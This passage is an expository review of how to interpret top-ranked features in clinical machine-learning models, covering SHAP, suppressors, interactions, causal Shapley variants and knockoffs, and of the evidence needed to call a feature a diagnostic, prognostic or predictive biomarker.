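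A feature with a low SHAP value can still predict fairly well on its own. Final lymphocyte percentage was a moderately good test, but in the logistic regression its mean absolute SHAP was less than 2% of that for lung bacteria. Redundancy is a likely reason, and there is some evidence for it. A model with only the top five features performed about as well as one with all 31, yet models with the other 26 still reached AUCs of up to 0.88. The weaker features therefore contained predictive information, but it added little to the full model.

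In *Machine learning constructs a diagnostic prediction model for gangrenous perforation*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 251 appendicitis patients aged 60 or over at one Chinese hospital. Of these, 69 had a gangrenous or perforated appendix. From 38 characteristics, the researchers selected three blood tests: white cell count, CRP and albumin. A logistic regression with these three had an average AUC of 0.756 in repeated cross-validation, and neither of two more complex models exceeded 0.757.

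CRP ranked first by SHAP in a boosted-tree model and performed closest to the combined models of any single test. The combined models improved on CRP only modestly (P = 0.0358) and beat white cell count and albumin by a clearer margin. The group averages and spreads in the 177 patients used for selection imply standalone AUCs of roughly 0.72 for CRP, 0.66 for white cell count and 0.65 for albumin, if the values are normally distributed. Three uncorrelated tests with those AUCs would together reach about 0.79. The real model's AUC is lower, which suggests that the tests overlap, and no unusual mechanism is needed to explain these results.

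The gain over CRP may be smaller than it looks. Cheng and colleagues chose the three tests using 70% of the patients and then cross-validated the models on all 251, so most of the patients in each test fold had already influenced the choice. Repeating cross-validation ten times on the same patients also makes a small difference look more certain than it is.

The selection also left out procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection that may have been the best single test. Its median was 0.84 micrograms per litre in patients with gangrene or perforation and 0.11 in the others. Its spread on a logarithmic scale implies a standalone AUC of about 0.75, close to that of the whole three-test model. The researchers dropped it because it was not significant in a regression with the eight other remaining candidates. This may be because it overlaps with CRP, or because a few extremely high values distorted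 its weight. The SHAP chart includes only the selected tests, so a reader who saw CRP at the top could not learn from it that procalcitonin might predict just as well.

### Finding known cancer biomarkers

If good markers are often weak alone, methods that score features jointly should find more of them than methods that test one feature at a time. In *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared 20 methods on data about genes, their activity and related molecules in tumours. The methods were tested on five tasks, which were predicting survival in three cancers and response to a drug in two others. For each task, the researchers counted how often a method ranked near the top at least one gene that clinical databases already list as a well-established biomarker. Most methods had 150 attempts, 30 for each task.

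| Method | How it scores genes | Attempts with a known biomarker in the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepKEGG | Jointly, using known biological pathways | 46 | 82 |
| DIABLO | Jointly | 45 | 49 |
| DeePathNet | Jointly, using known biological pathways | 44 (of 90) | 83 (of 90) |
| MOGONET | By removing one feature at a time from a model | 10 | 25 |
| MORE | By removing one feature at a time from a model | 1 | 9 |
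| DPM | By testing each gene separately | 0 | 8 |
| MOFA | Jointly, without using the outcome | 0 | 9 |
| P-Net | Jointly, using known biological pathways | 0 | 3 |

The paper concludes that scoring genes jointly consistently outperformed scoring them one at a time. The best methods all scored genes jointly, but joint scoring is not enough by itself, since P-Net also used it and found fewer biomarkers than MOGONET.

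Only DPM resembles a screen for standalone accuracy. It calculates a P-value for each gene in each type of data and merges them. MOGONET, MORE and a third method, MoAGL-SA, measure how much a model's performance drops without one feature, which is closer to conditional association. These three methods can therefore miss a gene that predicts well alone if other features carry the same information, so their poor results are weak evidence about screening features by their own accuracy.

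The two pathway-based methods that led the comparison may also have benefited from the genes they started with. Researchers know more about the pathways of prominent cancer genes, so established biomarkers are probably more common among the genes in pathway databases. Li, Du and colleagues attribute part of these methods' success to pathway knowledge, but the comparison does not separate its effect from that of joint scoring.

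DPM did much better on simulated data, where the researchers gave each true biomarker a different average level in the two groups, which made each one detectable by itself. Its failure in real tumours could mean that the known biomarkers had weak marginal associations, or that thousands of other genes had stronger ones without being established biomarkers. The benchmark modestly supports Bansal and Pepe's warning against discarding markers one at a time, but it doesn't show which known biomarkers, if any, would have been weak as single tests.

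## Tests that show why a top-ranked feature is weak alone

Nobody knows why the ovarian tumour model kept prolactin, because its developers did not test for interactions or suppression. A developer can usually narrow down the reason by fitting several more models to the same data. No single fit is enough, because an interacting feature, a suppressor and pure noise can all have a standalone AUC of 0.5.

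### Seven checks, in order

The developer should first test the whole model on unseen patients. If its AUC is no better than chance, as in the Mexican study of needle-free measures, there is no predictive performance for the importance ranking to explain, and the other checks are pointless. If the model predicts better than chance, every later comparison should use the same unseen patients or cross-validation folds. Otherwise, two models could perform differently only because they were tested on different patients.

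The next step is to fit the feature alone, using a model flexible enough to capture a curved relationship with the outcome. A low AUC can also mean that very few patients have the feature, or that doctors used it to select the patients. The developer should check the feature's distribution, sensitivity and specificity before searching for another feature that makes it more predictive.

Third, the developer removes the feature and trains the model again. Software settings that suit the full model may not suit the smaller one. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen warn about this problem in their own simulations, where they chose settings once, using all the features, to save computing time. A developer investigating one feature has enough computing time to choose them again. The form of the model may also have to change, as a simulation in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel,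 Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) showed. A gene affected the outcome partly through disease state, which had a curved effect. When they refitted the model without disease state but kept a straight-line effect for the gene, the model could not reproduce the curve.

Fourth, the developer pairs the feature with every other feature in turn and compares a model of each pair with a model of the partner alone. It helps to fit each pair with and without an interaction term. In the exclusive-or example, s₁ and s₂ together have an AUC of 0.50 in an additive model and 0.90 in a model that includes their product. In the urine example, adding concentration to a model with one protein raises the AUC from 0.69 to 0.76 without an interaction term.

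The fifth check splits the feature's SHAP value into a main effect and interactions. The split separates suppressors from interacting features only if the software uses marginal SHAP on the log-odds scale. Under conditional SHAP, a suppressor can look like an interacting feature. In the glucose example, learning the size of the breakfast first does not change the probability of diabetes, so carbohydrate has no main effect and its whole conditional SHAP value counts as interaction, even though the model is an ordinary logistic regression. Tree-based models can also show small interactions that are not real, because their predictions change in steps. Oh averages over many background records for this reason, and by default ignores effects smaller than a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output.

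Sixth, the developer measures the feature's correlation with the others, separately in patients with and without the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the two would be correlated in both groups, and a model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Exclusive-or partners are also correlated within each group, but in opposite directions. The correlation between s₁ and s₂ is 0.8 in patients with the outcome and −0.8 in patients without it.

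The correlation between s₁ and s₂ across all patients is zero, so it would hide this difference. Combining the groups can also produce a correlation that neither group has. Two markers that are uncorrelated within each group, but that both differ by two standard deviations between equally large groups, have an overall correlation of 0.5. Weak correlations within the groups are not enough to identify a suppressor either. If two independent yes-or-no risk factors are each present in half of patients and each raise the risk by 40 percentage points, from 10% with neither to 90% with both, their correlation is −0.19 in both groups.

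Finally, the developer repeats all the fits, including the search for a partner, on a few hundred bootstrap samples of the patients. Each sample contains some patients more than once, so the developer tests each model only on the patients its sample left out, about 37% of the total, to keep copies of the same patient from appearing in both the fitting and the test data.

The table shows the pattern to expect for each explanation. The numbers come from the constructed examples in earlier sections.

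| Check | Interacting feature (s₁) | Suppressor (urine concentration) | Best of twenty weak features | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the feature alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | About 0.50 |
| AUC of the model before and after removal | 0.95, 0.60 | 0.89, 0.73 | 0.84, 0.82 | No stable change |
| AUC of a partner without and with the feature | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.69, 0.76 | 0.58, 0.66 | No stable gain |
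| Does the pair need an interaction term? | Yes | No | No | No stable answer |
| Main part of the SHAP value | Interaction | Main effect | Main effect | Either |
| Correlation with the partner, with and without the outcome | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0 | No typical pattern |
| Results across resamples | Same partner, high cost of removal | Same partners, high cost of removal | Low cost of removal | Cost changes sign |

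### Where the patterns blur

If three balanced features act only together, fitting them in pairs does not reveal the interaction, and no two of them are correlated within the outcome groups. Removing any one of them still makes the full model much worse. To look for the features that the top-ranked one acts with, the developer can remove each of the other features in turn and check whether also removing the top-ranked one still makes the model worse. For example, once s₂ is gone, removing s₁ as well leaves the AUC at 0.60. In a model with 79 features, this search takes 156 fits, whereas an exhaustive search would have to test 3,003 sets of three that include the top-ranked feature.

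Near-duplicates can make an interacting feature look unimportant. Suppose the outcome is the product of two unrelated measurements, Z and W, plus noise, and the records also contain Q, a proxy for Z. If Q and Z have a correlation of 0.9, the formulas in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, who use this example, give the following shares of the variance that the features can explain.

| Feature | Alone | Lost when the feature is removed | Shapley share |
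|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| W | 0% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Q | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |

Z and W are equally necessary to the interaction, but a refitted model can use Q instead of Z. A developer who saw only the 19% might conclude that Z matters little. If Q were an exact copy of Z, removing Z would not affect the model's performance at all. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore assume that analysts have filtered out repeated features, or chosen one to represent each group, before they measure importance. Removing Z and Q together would also show the full effect on performance.

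In small studies, several columns of the table may fit the results equally well. With 100 patients in each group, the AUC of a worthless feature usually falls between 0.42 and 0.58, and the correlation between two unrelated features within one group usually lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Removing the best of the twenty weak features lowers the AUC by only 0.017, which is less than the standard error of either model's AUC in a study of that size. Comparing the two models on the same patients reduces the error, since both put many of the same pairs of patients in the wrong order, but may not reduce it enough to detect the drop.

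Searching for a partner also produces false positives. A feature in a model with 79 inputs has 78 possible partners, and at a threshold of P < 0.05 about four of them would appear to interact with it by chance. Testing all 3,081 pairs would give about 154 false positives. To see how large a gain chance can produce, the developer can shuffle the feature's values among the patients, repeat the search and record the best result, doing this several hundred times. If the shuffled feature often does as well as the real one, the interaction is probably due to chance.

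Testing fewer pairs also helps. Oh's method first ranks the features by how strongly each interacts with all the others combined, then examines only the 66 pairs among the top 12. In tests on fitted models, the pairs it identified as strongest were correct 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for methods designed to measure interactions. The search uses the model's output rather than patients' outcomes, so it can find interactions that the model learned from noise. A developer could run the search on the training patients' data and then test the strongest pairs against the outcomes of other patients.

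The learning algorithm also affects the results of these tests. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared boosted trees with tabular foundation models, which are pretrained and use a study's labelled patients as context instead of fitting new weights. In simulated data with known answers, the foundation models were better at ranking features by standalone importance. They were also better on average at estimating how much prediction worsens when a feature is removed, though on this test they often identified the important features no more accurately than boosted trees.

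### Refitting each feature separately

Several recent methods try to build some of these distinctions into the importance score itself. The simplest gives suppressors a score of zero by relating each feature to the model's output separately. Wilming and colleagues describe the original version, which Stefan Haufe and others published in 2014 for linear models. It replaces a feature's weight with a covariance:

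importance of feature j = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

The inputs are the patients' features and the model's outputs. In the glucose example, the log-odds are 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate − 43.7, and the covariance for carbohydrate is

0.4 × 0.4 × 25² − 0.16 × 25² = 100 − 100 = 0

Large breakfasts lower the output directly, but they also raise glucose, which raises the output by the same amount, so breakfast size has a covariance of zero. Glucose has a covariance of about 122, so it keeps its importance. But the covariance for s₁ in the exclusive-or example is also zero, so this method would miss the most important pair of features in that model.

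*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that add up a separate curve for each feature. Such a curve can rise or fall steeply even when the feature has no association with the outcome. The paper's method, PatternGAM, fits a separate logistic regression with each fitted curve as the only predictor, which gives the curve a new weight and constant. A suppressor's new curve should be flat. The method requires the additive model and the outcome labels, and it assumes that the original curve has a suitable shape for predicting the outcome alone.

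Clark and colleagues applied PatternGAM to a model of mortality trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They compared the original curves with the refitted ones and found three kinds of feature: those that predicted death on their own but that the model did not use, those that the model used although they were uninformative alone, and those that the model used in the opposite direction to their own association with death. This is nearly what a developer needs to know about a top-ranked feature. However, the true role of each feature in these patients is unknown, so the result does not show that PatternGAM classified them correctly.

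*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduced PatternLocal, a method that explains one case at a time. It first fits a linear approximation to the model around that case. It then calculates the approximation's output for training cases and measures how each feature varies with that output, giving more weight to cases near the one being explained. This gives each feature an importance score for that case.

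An example in the paper shows that this approach can keep an interaction and still remove a suppressor. The outcome depends on whether two hidden signals, a and b, have the same sign. The model receives the measurements a + d, b − d and d, where d is a disturbance. Near a case with a = 2 and b = −1, the linear approximation gives these measurements weights in the ratio −1 : 2 : 3, so the suppressor d has the largest weight. PatternLocal changes the ratio to −1 : 2 : 0.

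That calculation uses the covariances among all cases. If the method used only cases in a very small neighbourhood, the three measurements would be almost uncorrelated there, and d would regain its weight. The result therefore depends critically on the neighbourhood's size. Gjølbye and colleagues chose settings like this by comparing the explanations with the known correct answers in a validation set, which is impossible with real patients.

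With settings chosen this way, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other explanation methods on artificial images whose classes depended on an exclusive-or relation between two shapes. When the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. PatternLocal also needs enough training cases near the one it explains. It deliberately uses the model's output rather than the true outcome, so it explains what the model has learned even if the model is wrong. A developer would therefore still have to check a highlighted feature against patients' outcomes.

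### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley ("cc" stands for "causal context") keeps the averaging in ordinary Shapley values but replaces conditioning on the other features with intervening on them. Conditioning on a glucose of 135 means looking at patients whose glucose happens to be 135. In that group, patients without diabetes ate 92.5 grams of carbohydrate on average and patients with diabetes only 42.5, because those without diabetes had to eat more to reach the same glucose. Intervening means supposing that everybody's glucose were set to 135, whatever they ate and whether or not they have diabetes. The carbohydrate eaten at breakfast then provides no information about diabetes, so it scores zero.

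For feature Xⱼ and a set S of other features, the quantity that cc-Shapley averages is

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where "do" marks an intervention. The method only observes Xⱼ itself, because otherwise a symptom or test result that the disease causes could never be important.

The inputs are patient data and a causal diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The analyst fits a model of each variable from its direct causes, then simulates patients while drawing the values of S independently of their usual causes. The analyst then trains two prediction models on the simulated patients, one with Xⱼ and one without it. The difference between their predictions is the quantity above. The diagram must be correct, and no two of its variables may share an unmeasured cause.

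For the patient with a glucose of 135 and a 50-gram breakfast, ordinary Shapley values give 0.49 to glucose and 0.27 to carbohydrate, which together account for the whole rise above the average risk. cc-Shapley also gives 0.49 to glucose, but 0 to carbohydrate. The cc-Shapley scores don't add up to the prediction, so they cannot fully explain how the model reached it.

Martin and Haufe compared one feature's regression weight alone with its weight after conditioning or intervening on a second feature, using 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, as glucose is of breakfast and diabetes, conditioning on it often changed the weight greatly, but intervening on it barely changed the weight. An algorithm could infer the causal diagrams from the data because the systems were linear and the noise was not normally distributed. Clinical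 data may not meet those conditions.

They also applied cc-Shapley to the data on eight proteins, using a published causal diagram. PKC's ordinary Shapley values for predicting PKA were mixed or negative, but cc-Shapley preserved its slight positive standalone association. High levels of P38 often had negative ordinary values too, and cc-Shapley again agreed better with the standalone association. For Jnk, the two methods gave similar results.

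This is encouraging but weak evidence. Martin and Haufe used a version of the data that already sorted each measurement into three levels, and the scores come from simulated data. Nobody knows the correct importance of these proteins, so agreement with the standalone association does not prove accuracy. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, each has 524,288 possible sets of other features, and each set requires two fitted models. Martin and Haufe did not test faster approximations.

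### Asymmetric Shapley values for genes and disease state

Asymmetric Shapley values require only a partial causal order of the features, which is less causal knowledge than cc-Shapley requires. Van de Wiel and colleagues adapted them for models that combine thousands of gene measurements with a few clinical features. Genes may affect survival partly by making a tumour more advanced. If the model already includes the tumour's stage, adding gene measurements may improve it only slightly, and researchers may wrongly conclude that genes are irrelevant to the disease.

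With genes, disease state and one other feature, ordinary Shapley values average over six orders. Asymmetric Shapley values average over only the three in which genes come before disease state. Suppose a survival model uses only genes and disease state, and its C-index is 0.65 with genes alone, 0.70 with disease state alone and 0.73 with both. Under ordinary Shapley values, genes score 0.09 and disease state scores 0.14. If genes must come first, they score 0.15 and disease state scores 0.08. In this two-feature case, the asymmetric score for genes equals their standalone gain over guessing.

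Van de Wiel and colleagues applied the method to 845 patients with colorectal cancer, training a random forest on 676 and testing it on 169. The C-index was 0.754 with genes and 0.731 without them. The full model's C-index exceeds 0.5 by 0.254, and the table shows how the two versions divide that difference.

| Feature | Ordinary Shapley share | Share when genes come before disease state |
|---|---|---|
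| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Disease state | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Sex | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The change in the genes' share comes from the assumed order, because the model, its predictions and the patients are the same in both columns. By contrast, the 0.023 drop when the researchers removed the genes estimates how much a clinic would lose by not measuring them, and it is very uncertain because there were only 169 test patients. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against giving asymmetric Shapley values a causal interpretation without further assumptions.

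Martin and Haufe found that a modified version of the method gives carbohydrate a score of zero in the glucose example, because breakfast comes before glucose in the causal order. But it can also give zero to a good test. Suppose that a disease raises one protein, which in turn raises a second. The second protein could be an accurate test by itself, but it scores zero because it comes after the first in the causal order and adds no information beyond it. If causation ran the other way, from the second protein through the first to the disease, the second would get a nonzero score.

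### Conditional independence tests and knockoffs

A conditional independence test checks whether a feature is associated with the outcome once the other features are taken into account. It requires patient data with outcomes and usually produces a P-value. Van de Wiel and colleagues developed a version based on Shapley values. They match test patients for whom the other features make similar contributions to the prediction, then shuffle the feature's Shapley values within the matched groups. If the real values follow the outcomes much more closely than the shuffled ones, the feature probably adds information. The test relies on the matching being close enough to remove the influence of the other features, and it does not account for the uncertainty in training the model.

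In the colorectal cancer data, the matching test gave a similar pattern of results to a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well a model fits the outcomes with and without the feature's Shapley values. With ordinary Shapley values, the likelihood-ratio test gave P-values of about 0.00002 for genes and 0.0000002 for disease state, but 0.76 for tumour site. The matching test generally gave larger P-values, as expected from a method that makes fewer assumptions.

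Knockoffs test many features together. The software creates a synthetic copy of each feature. Each copy has the same relation to the other features as the original, but no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide. The analyst then trains a model on the real features and the copies, and keeps the features that score well above their copies. The cut-off limits the expected share of false discoveries, for example to 10%. The method relies on an accurate model of the features' joint distribution, which is difficult to build with hundreds of correlated laboratory values.

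In the tumour data of Raskutti and colleagues, the knockoff result for beta-catenin is evidence that the other molecules contain the same information, but it does not show that beta-catenin would be a poor test on its own.

Both methods can provide stronger evidence that a feature adds something than an informal comparison of models can, but they don't show why it does. An ideal conditional test would detect both carbohydrate and s₁. But a knockoff analysis that scored features by their weights in an additive regression would miss the exclusive-or, because s₁ and its copy would both score near zero.

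### The disagreement over suppressors and interactions

Haufe is an author of all the separate refitting methods and of cc-Shapley, so the differences between them partly reflect one research group changing its approach. Martin and Haufe object that examining features one at a time misses interactions. This objection applies to the covariance for linear models and to any one-feature fit to the outcome. It applies less well to PatternLocal, which keeps the interacting pair in its own example, and to the method of Clark and colleagues, which they extended to pairs of features.

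| Method | Credit for a pure suppressor | Credit for an exclusive-or pair | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature refit | None | None | Enough patients |
| PatternLocal | None in the worked example | Yes | Similar training cases and a suitable neighbourhood size |
| cc-Shapley | None | Yes, if both features cause the outcome | A correct causal diagram |
| Asymmetric Shapley | None if it comes before the feature it corrects | Depends on the order | A correct partial order |
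| Conditional tests and knockoffs | Detected | Detected if the score can capture interactions | An accurate way to account for the other features |

cc-Shapley can exclude suppressors and keep interactions, but the diagram determines which is which. Suppose that half of patients are women and that half of each sex have a disease. A hormone is normally low in women and high in men, but the disease reverses this, so women with the disease have the same levels as healthy men, and men with the disease have the same levels as healthy women. Neither sex nor the hormone level predicts the disease alone, but together they predict it well. In the correct diagram, sex and the disease both affect the hormone, so cc-Shapley gives all the credit to the hormone and none to sex. If an analyst mistakenly drew arrows from sex and the hormone to the disease, both would receive credit.

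Both diagrams can produce exactly the same patient records, so collecting more of them would not reveal the mistake. The analyst would need outside knowledge, for instance that the hormone changes only after the disease begins. A developer who wants to know only whether the hormone works as a single test doesn't need the diagram and can instead fit a model with the hormone alone in the right patients. cc-Shapley is more useful for research into causes, where there are few features and experts can justify the arrows in the diagram.

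## What must be shown before a top-ranked feature is called a biomarker

A developer who knows why a feature ranks first may still not know whether doctors should use it, because that depends on the decision they would base on it. Researchers use the word "biomarker" both for a measurement that confirms a diagnosis and for one that guides the choice of a drug, but the two need different evidence.

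### Diagnostic, prognostic and predictive biomarkers

The FDA and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) define these terms in a shared glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016). The FDA says the glossary also meets a legal requirement to classify biomarkers for drug development.

| Kind of biomarker | What it does | Example from the glossary |
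|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Detects or confirms a disease, or identifies a subtype of it | Chloride in sweat, for cystic fibrosis |
| Prognostic | Indicates how likely a future event is in patients who already have a disease | Gleason score, for the progression of prostate cancer |
| Predictive | Identifies people who are more likely than similar people to benefit from a treatment or be harmed by it | The gene variant HLA-B*5701, for severe skin reactions to the HIV drug abacavir |

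In machine learning, any feature that helps forecast an outcome is "predictive", but in the glossary the word applies only to features that show who will respond differently to a treatment or another exposure, such as radiation.

One measurement can be several kinds of biomarker. Mutations in the genes *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* are prognostic when doctors use them to estimate a breast cancer patient's risk of a second breast cancer. They are predictive when doctors use them to find ovarian cancer patients likely to respond to drugs called PARP inhibitors. An importance rank comes from one model of one outcome, so it cannot establish which of these uses is justified.

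Diagnostic and prognostic biomarkers separate patients by outcome, and the AUC measures how well they do so. A predictive biomarker separates patients by the effect of a treatment, so its AUC for the outcome can be exactly 0.5.

### A marker with an AUC of 0.5 that improves treatment

In a hypothetical trial of 400 patients with a disease, half carry a marker. The researchers randomly assign half of the carriers and half of the non-carriers to a new drug, and the rest to the usual treatment as the control.

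| | Responded to the drug | Responded to the control | Responded, both treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker-positive | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Marker-negative | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| All patients | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

The response rate is 40% with or without the marker, so the marker alone has an AUC of 0.5. The drug also looks no better than the usual treatment, because 40% of patients respond to each. But if doctors gave the drug to marker-positive patients and the usual treatment to the rest, 60% would respond.

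This is a noisy exclusive-or relation between the marker and the treatment. If a model includes both, each has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.10, all of it from their interaction. The marker could therefore rank at or near the top of the chart, and in this case the high rank would be justified.

However, a high rank does not show that a marker is predictive in the glossary's sense. The next table compares four constructed markers, each present in half of patients. The second is the marker from the trial, and the others follow patterns that the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group illustrates with survival curves.

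| Response on drug and on control, marker-positive | Response on drug and on control, marker-negative | AUC among patients on the drug | Does the marker help to choose a treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 20%, 20% | 0.71 | No |
| 60%, 20% | 20%, 60% | 0.71 | Yes |
| 60%, 20% | 60%, 60% | 0.50 | Yes, because marker-negative patients do not need the drug |
| 80%, 40% | 50%, 40% | 0.66 | Only if the drug has serious drawbacks |

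Many clinical classifiers are trained on the records of patients who all had the same treatment. Nobody could tell the first marker from the second using such records. The first is purely prognostic, so choosing treatment by it would achieve nothing. The third marker would look worthless in these records, although it identifies the only patients who benefit from the drug.

Researchers therefore have to compare the treatment with a control in patients with and without the marker, usually in a randomized trial (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Predictive Biomarker*, 2016). But when early evidence suggested that the drug vemurafenib would not work in melanomas without a particular *BRAF* mutation, for example, researchers ran the main trials only in patients whose tumours had it.

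The analysis has to test whether the marker and the treatment interact. *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* adds that researchers should choose the performance measure before analysing any samples. It also says that only some interactions lead to better outcomes for patients. For the fourth marker in the table, the drug is the better choice for both groups, so knowing a patient's marker status would not change the choice of treatment.

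A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an interaction as to detect an overall treatment effect of the same size. This is because, with four equal groups, the standard error of the difference between two subgroups' treatment effects is about twice that of the overall treatment effect.

An alternative to a regression model is to draw a separate ROC curve for each arm of the trial and measure the area between the curves, a method presented at a conference (*Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*). In the constructed trial, the marker has an AUC of 0.71 on the drug and 0.29 on the control, so the area between the curves is 0.42.

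Candidates often fail such tests. *An individualized decision between physical therapy or surgery for patients* examined whether patients' characteristics before treatment could guide the choice between physical therapy and surgery for a torn meniscus in the knee. Even with a lenient threshold of P < 0.1 for possible interactions, the researchers concluded that none of the continuous markers could support the decision.

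### Matching the evidence to the claim

A claim about a biomarker usually takes one of five forms, and an importance chart is not enough for any of them.

| Claim about the feature | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It works as a single test | Sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, in the kind of patients who would have the test |
| It improves on current practice | Better predictions than the best existing model or test gives for the same patients |
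| It belongs in a panel | Validation of the whole panel, with its formula and cut-off fixed in advance |
| It shows who should have a treatment | A comparison of treatment and control in patients with and without the marker |
| Treating it would help patients | Trials in which changing the measurement also changes the outcome |

The threshold for a single test should depend on the consequences of each kind of error. Van Calster and colleagues reject the common choice of the cut-off that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity, because it gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, experts often recommend a threshold of 10%. A surgeon who uses it accepts up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each cancer treated properly. At that threshold, ADNEX identified 414 of 434 malignant tumours (sensitivity 95%) and correctly ruled out cancer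 in 296 of 460 benign ones (specificity 64%).

A strong association does not meet this standard, since even a feature with a large odds ratio can have low sensitivity. The acceptable balance between sensitivity and specificity depends on the setting. The glossary recommends favouring specificity when screening healthy people, most of whom do not have the disease, and sensitivity when examining high-risk patients who would benefit from early treatment.

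Evidence that a panel works does not show that each biomarker in it works alone. According to the glossary, regulators accepted KIM-1, a urine protein that rises after kidney injury, only as part of a panel. A laboratory could not cite that decision to justify selling a test for KIM-1 alone. A panel also needs its own validation in the right patients, as the OvaSure case showed.

Claims about treatment need the strongest evidence. After a heart attack, having more than ten premature ventricular beats per hour strongly predicts sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, three drugs substantially reduced these beats, but markedly more patients died. The beats were a good prognostic biomarker but a bad treatment target, at least for these drugs, which may have caused harm in other ways. By contrast, lowering blood pressure reliably reduces strokes and heart attacks, so regulators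 accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a drug works.

### What a feature adds to current practice

A new test rarely replaces everything a doctor already knows. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* describes the appropriate comparison, between a model with only the established clinical variables and one that also includes the new marker. The improvement from adding the marker is its incremental value, usually measured by the change in AUC.

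In *Triglyceride–glucose index and hyperhomocysteinemia within a cardiovascular–kidney–metabolic biomarker network*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the triglyceride-glucose index, a marker of insulin resistance that combines two fasting blood tests. They studied 31,116 adults who had health examinations at a Chinese hospital. Of these, 7,399 had the outcome, a high blood level of homocysteine, which is an amino acid associated with vascular disease.

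| Model | AUC in the test group |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, body mass index, waist size and blood pressure | 0.651 |
| The same, plus the triglyceride-glucose index | 0.651 |
| The same, plus the index, C-reactive protein, creatinine, uric acid and urea | 0.679 |
| Boosted trees with 18 features | 0.679 |

The index added essentially nothing (P = 0.705) and was not among the ten highest-ranked features by SHAP. But it was clearly associated with high homocysteine in a regression that adjusted for many other measurements, with each one-unit increase multiplying the odds by 0.819 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.877). An association of this strength is easy to detect in over 31,000 people, but if the measurements are normally distributed, it would raise an AUC of 0.68 by about 0.003 at most.

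The direction of the association is also misleading. Before adjustment, high homocysteine was more common in people with a higher index, but the association reversed once the regression included body size and blood pressure. Liu and colleagues suggest suppression among overlapping measurements as one possible reason, and they warn against concluding that a high index protects anyone.

Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, ranked first. Creatinine alone has an estimated AUC of about 0.66, based on the group averages and spreads, which is about the same as the whole basic model's. Part of this accuracy probably comes from sex, because men tend to have higher creatinine and made up 86% of the people with high homocysteine but 63% of the others. The researchers present the ranking as exploratory and do not propose a clinical test.

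The result of such a comparison depends on how good the existing model is. In the earlier constructed example of twenty weak features, one of the nineteen weakest has an AUC of 0.584 on its own, but adding it to the other nineteen raises the AUC only from 0.833 to 0.839. A researcher who compares a new marker with a poor version of current practice will therefore tend to exaggerate what the marker adds.

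*Assessment of Claims of Improved Prediction Beyond the Framingham Risk Score* (Tzoulaki, Liberopoulos and Ioannidis, 2009) reviewed 79 studies that added new predictors to a standard score for heart disease risk. In 63 of them (80%), the researchers claimed some improvement. Among the studies that reported AUCs both with and without the new predictors, the median was 0.74 for the standard score alone and 0.75 with the new predictors. Gains in AUC of 0.05 or more appeared only where the standard score had an AUC of 0.72 or less.

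In 49 of the studies, the researchers did not calculate or use the standard score as its developers intended. Some dropped risk factors such as diabetes, and others replaced the continuous score with a few categories. In 41 studies, they did not examine the outcome the score was designed to predict. Tzoulaki and colleagues also found larger gains where researchers tried several ways of coding the new predictor but reported only one AUC.

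### Reclassification measures and their faults

Some researchers consider the AUC too insensitive, because a useful marker may barely change it. In 2008, Michael Pencina and colleagues proposed the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which counts how many patients a new marker moves between risk categories:

NRI = (share of patients with the outcome who move up − share who move down) + (share of patients without the outcome who move down − share who move up)

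Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome and doctors treat anyone with a risk above 20%. Adding a marker to the model moves 8 patients with the outcome and 45 without it from below 20% to above. The NRI is 8/100 − 45/900 = 0.03, which looks like an improvement.

However, only 8 of the 53 patients, or 15%, had the outcome. The new model overestimated their risk, and by the doctors' standard they should not have been treated. This error raises the NRI because the NRI gives equal weight to patients with and without the outcome, although there are nine times as many without it. With a single threshold, the NRI is the change in sensitivity plus the change in specificity, so Van Calster and colleagues' objection to maximizing that sum applies here too.

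*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* recommends tabulating the patients who change risk category between models and comparing their observed risk with the risk each model predicts, which would reveal the problem. The paper describes such tables as most useful when the categories already guide treatment.

The continuous NRI, a version without categories, counts every increase or decrease in predicted risk, however small. In the example of twenty weak features, the feature that raises the AUC by 0.006 has a continuous NRI of 0.24. This value would be the same if the existing model were much better or much worse, because the calculation ignores how much each patient's risk changes.

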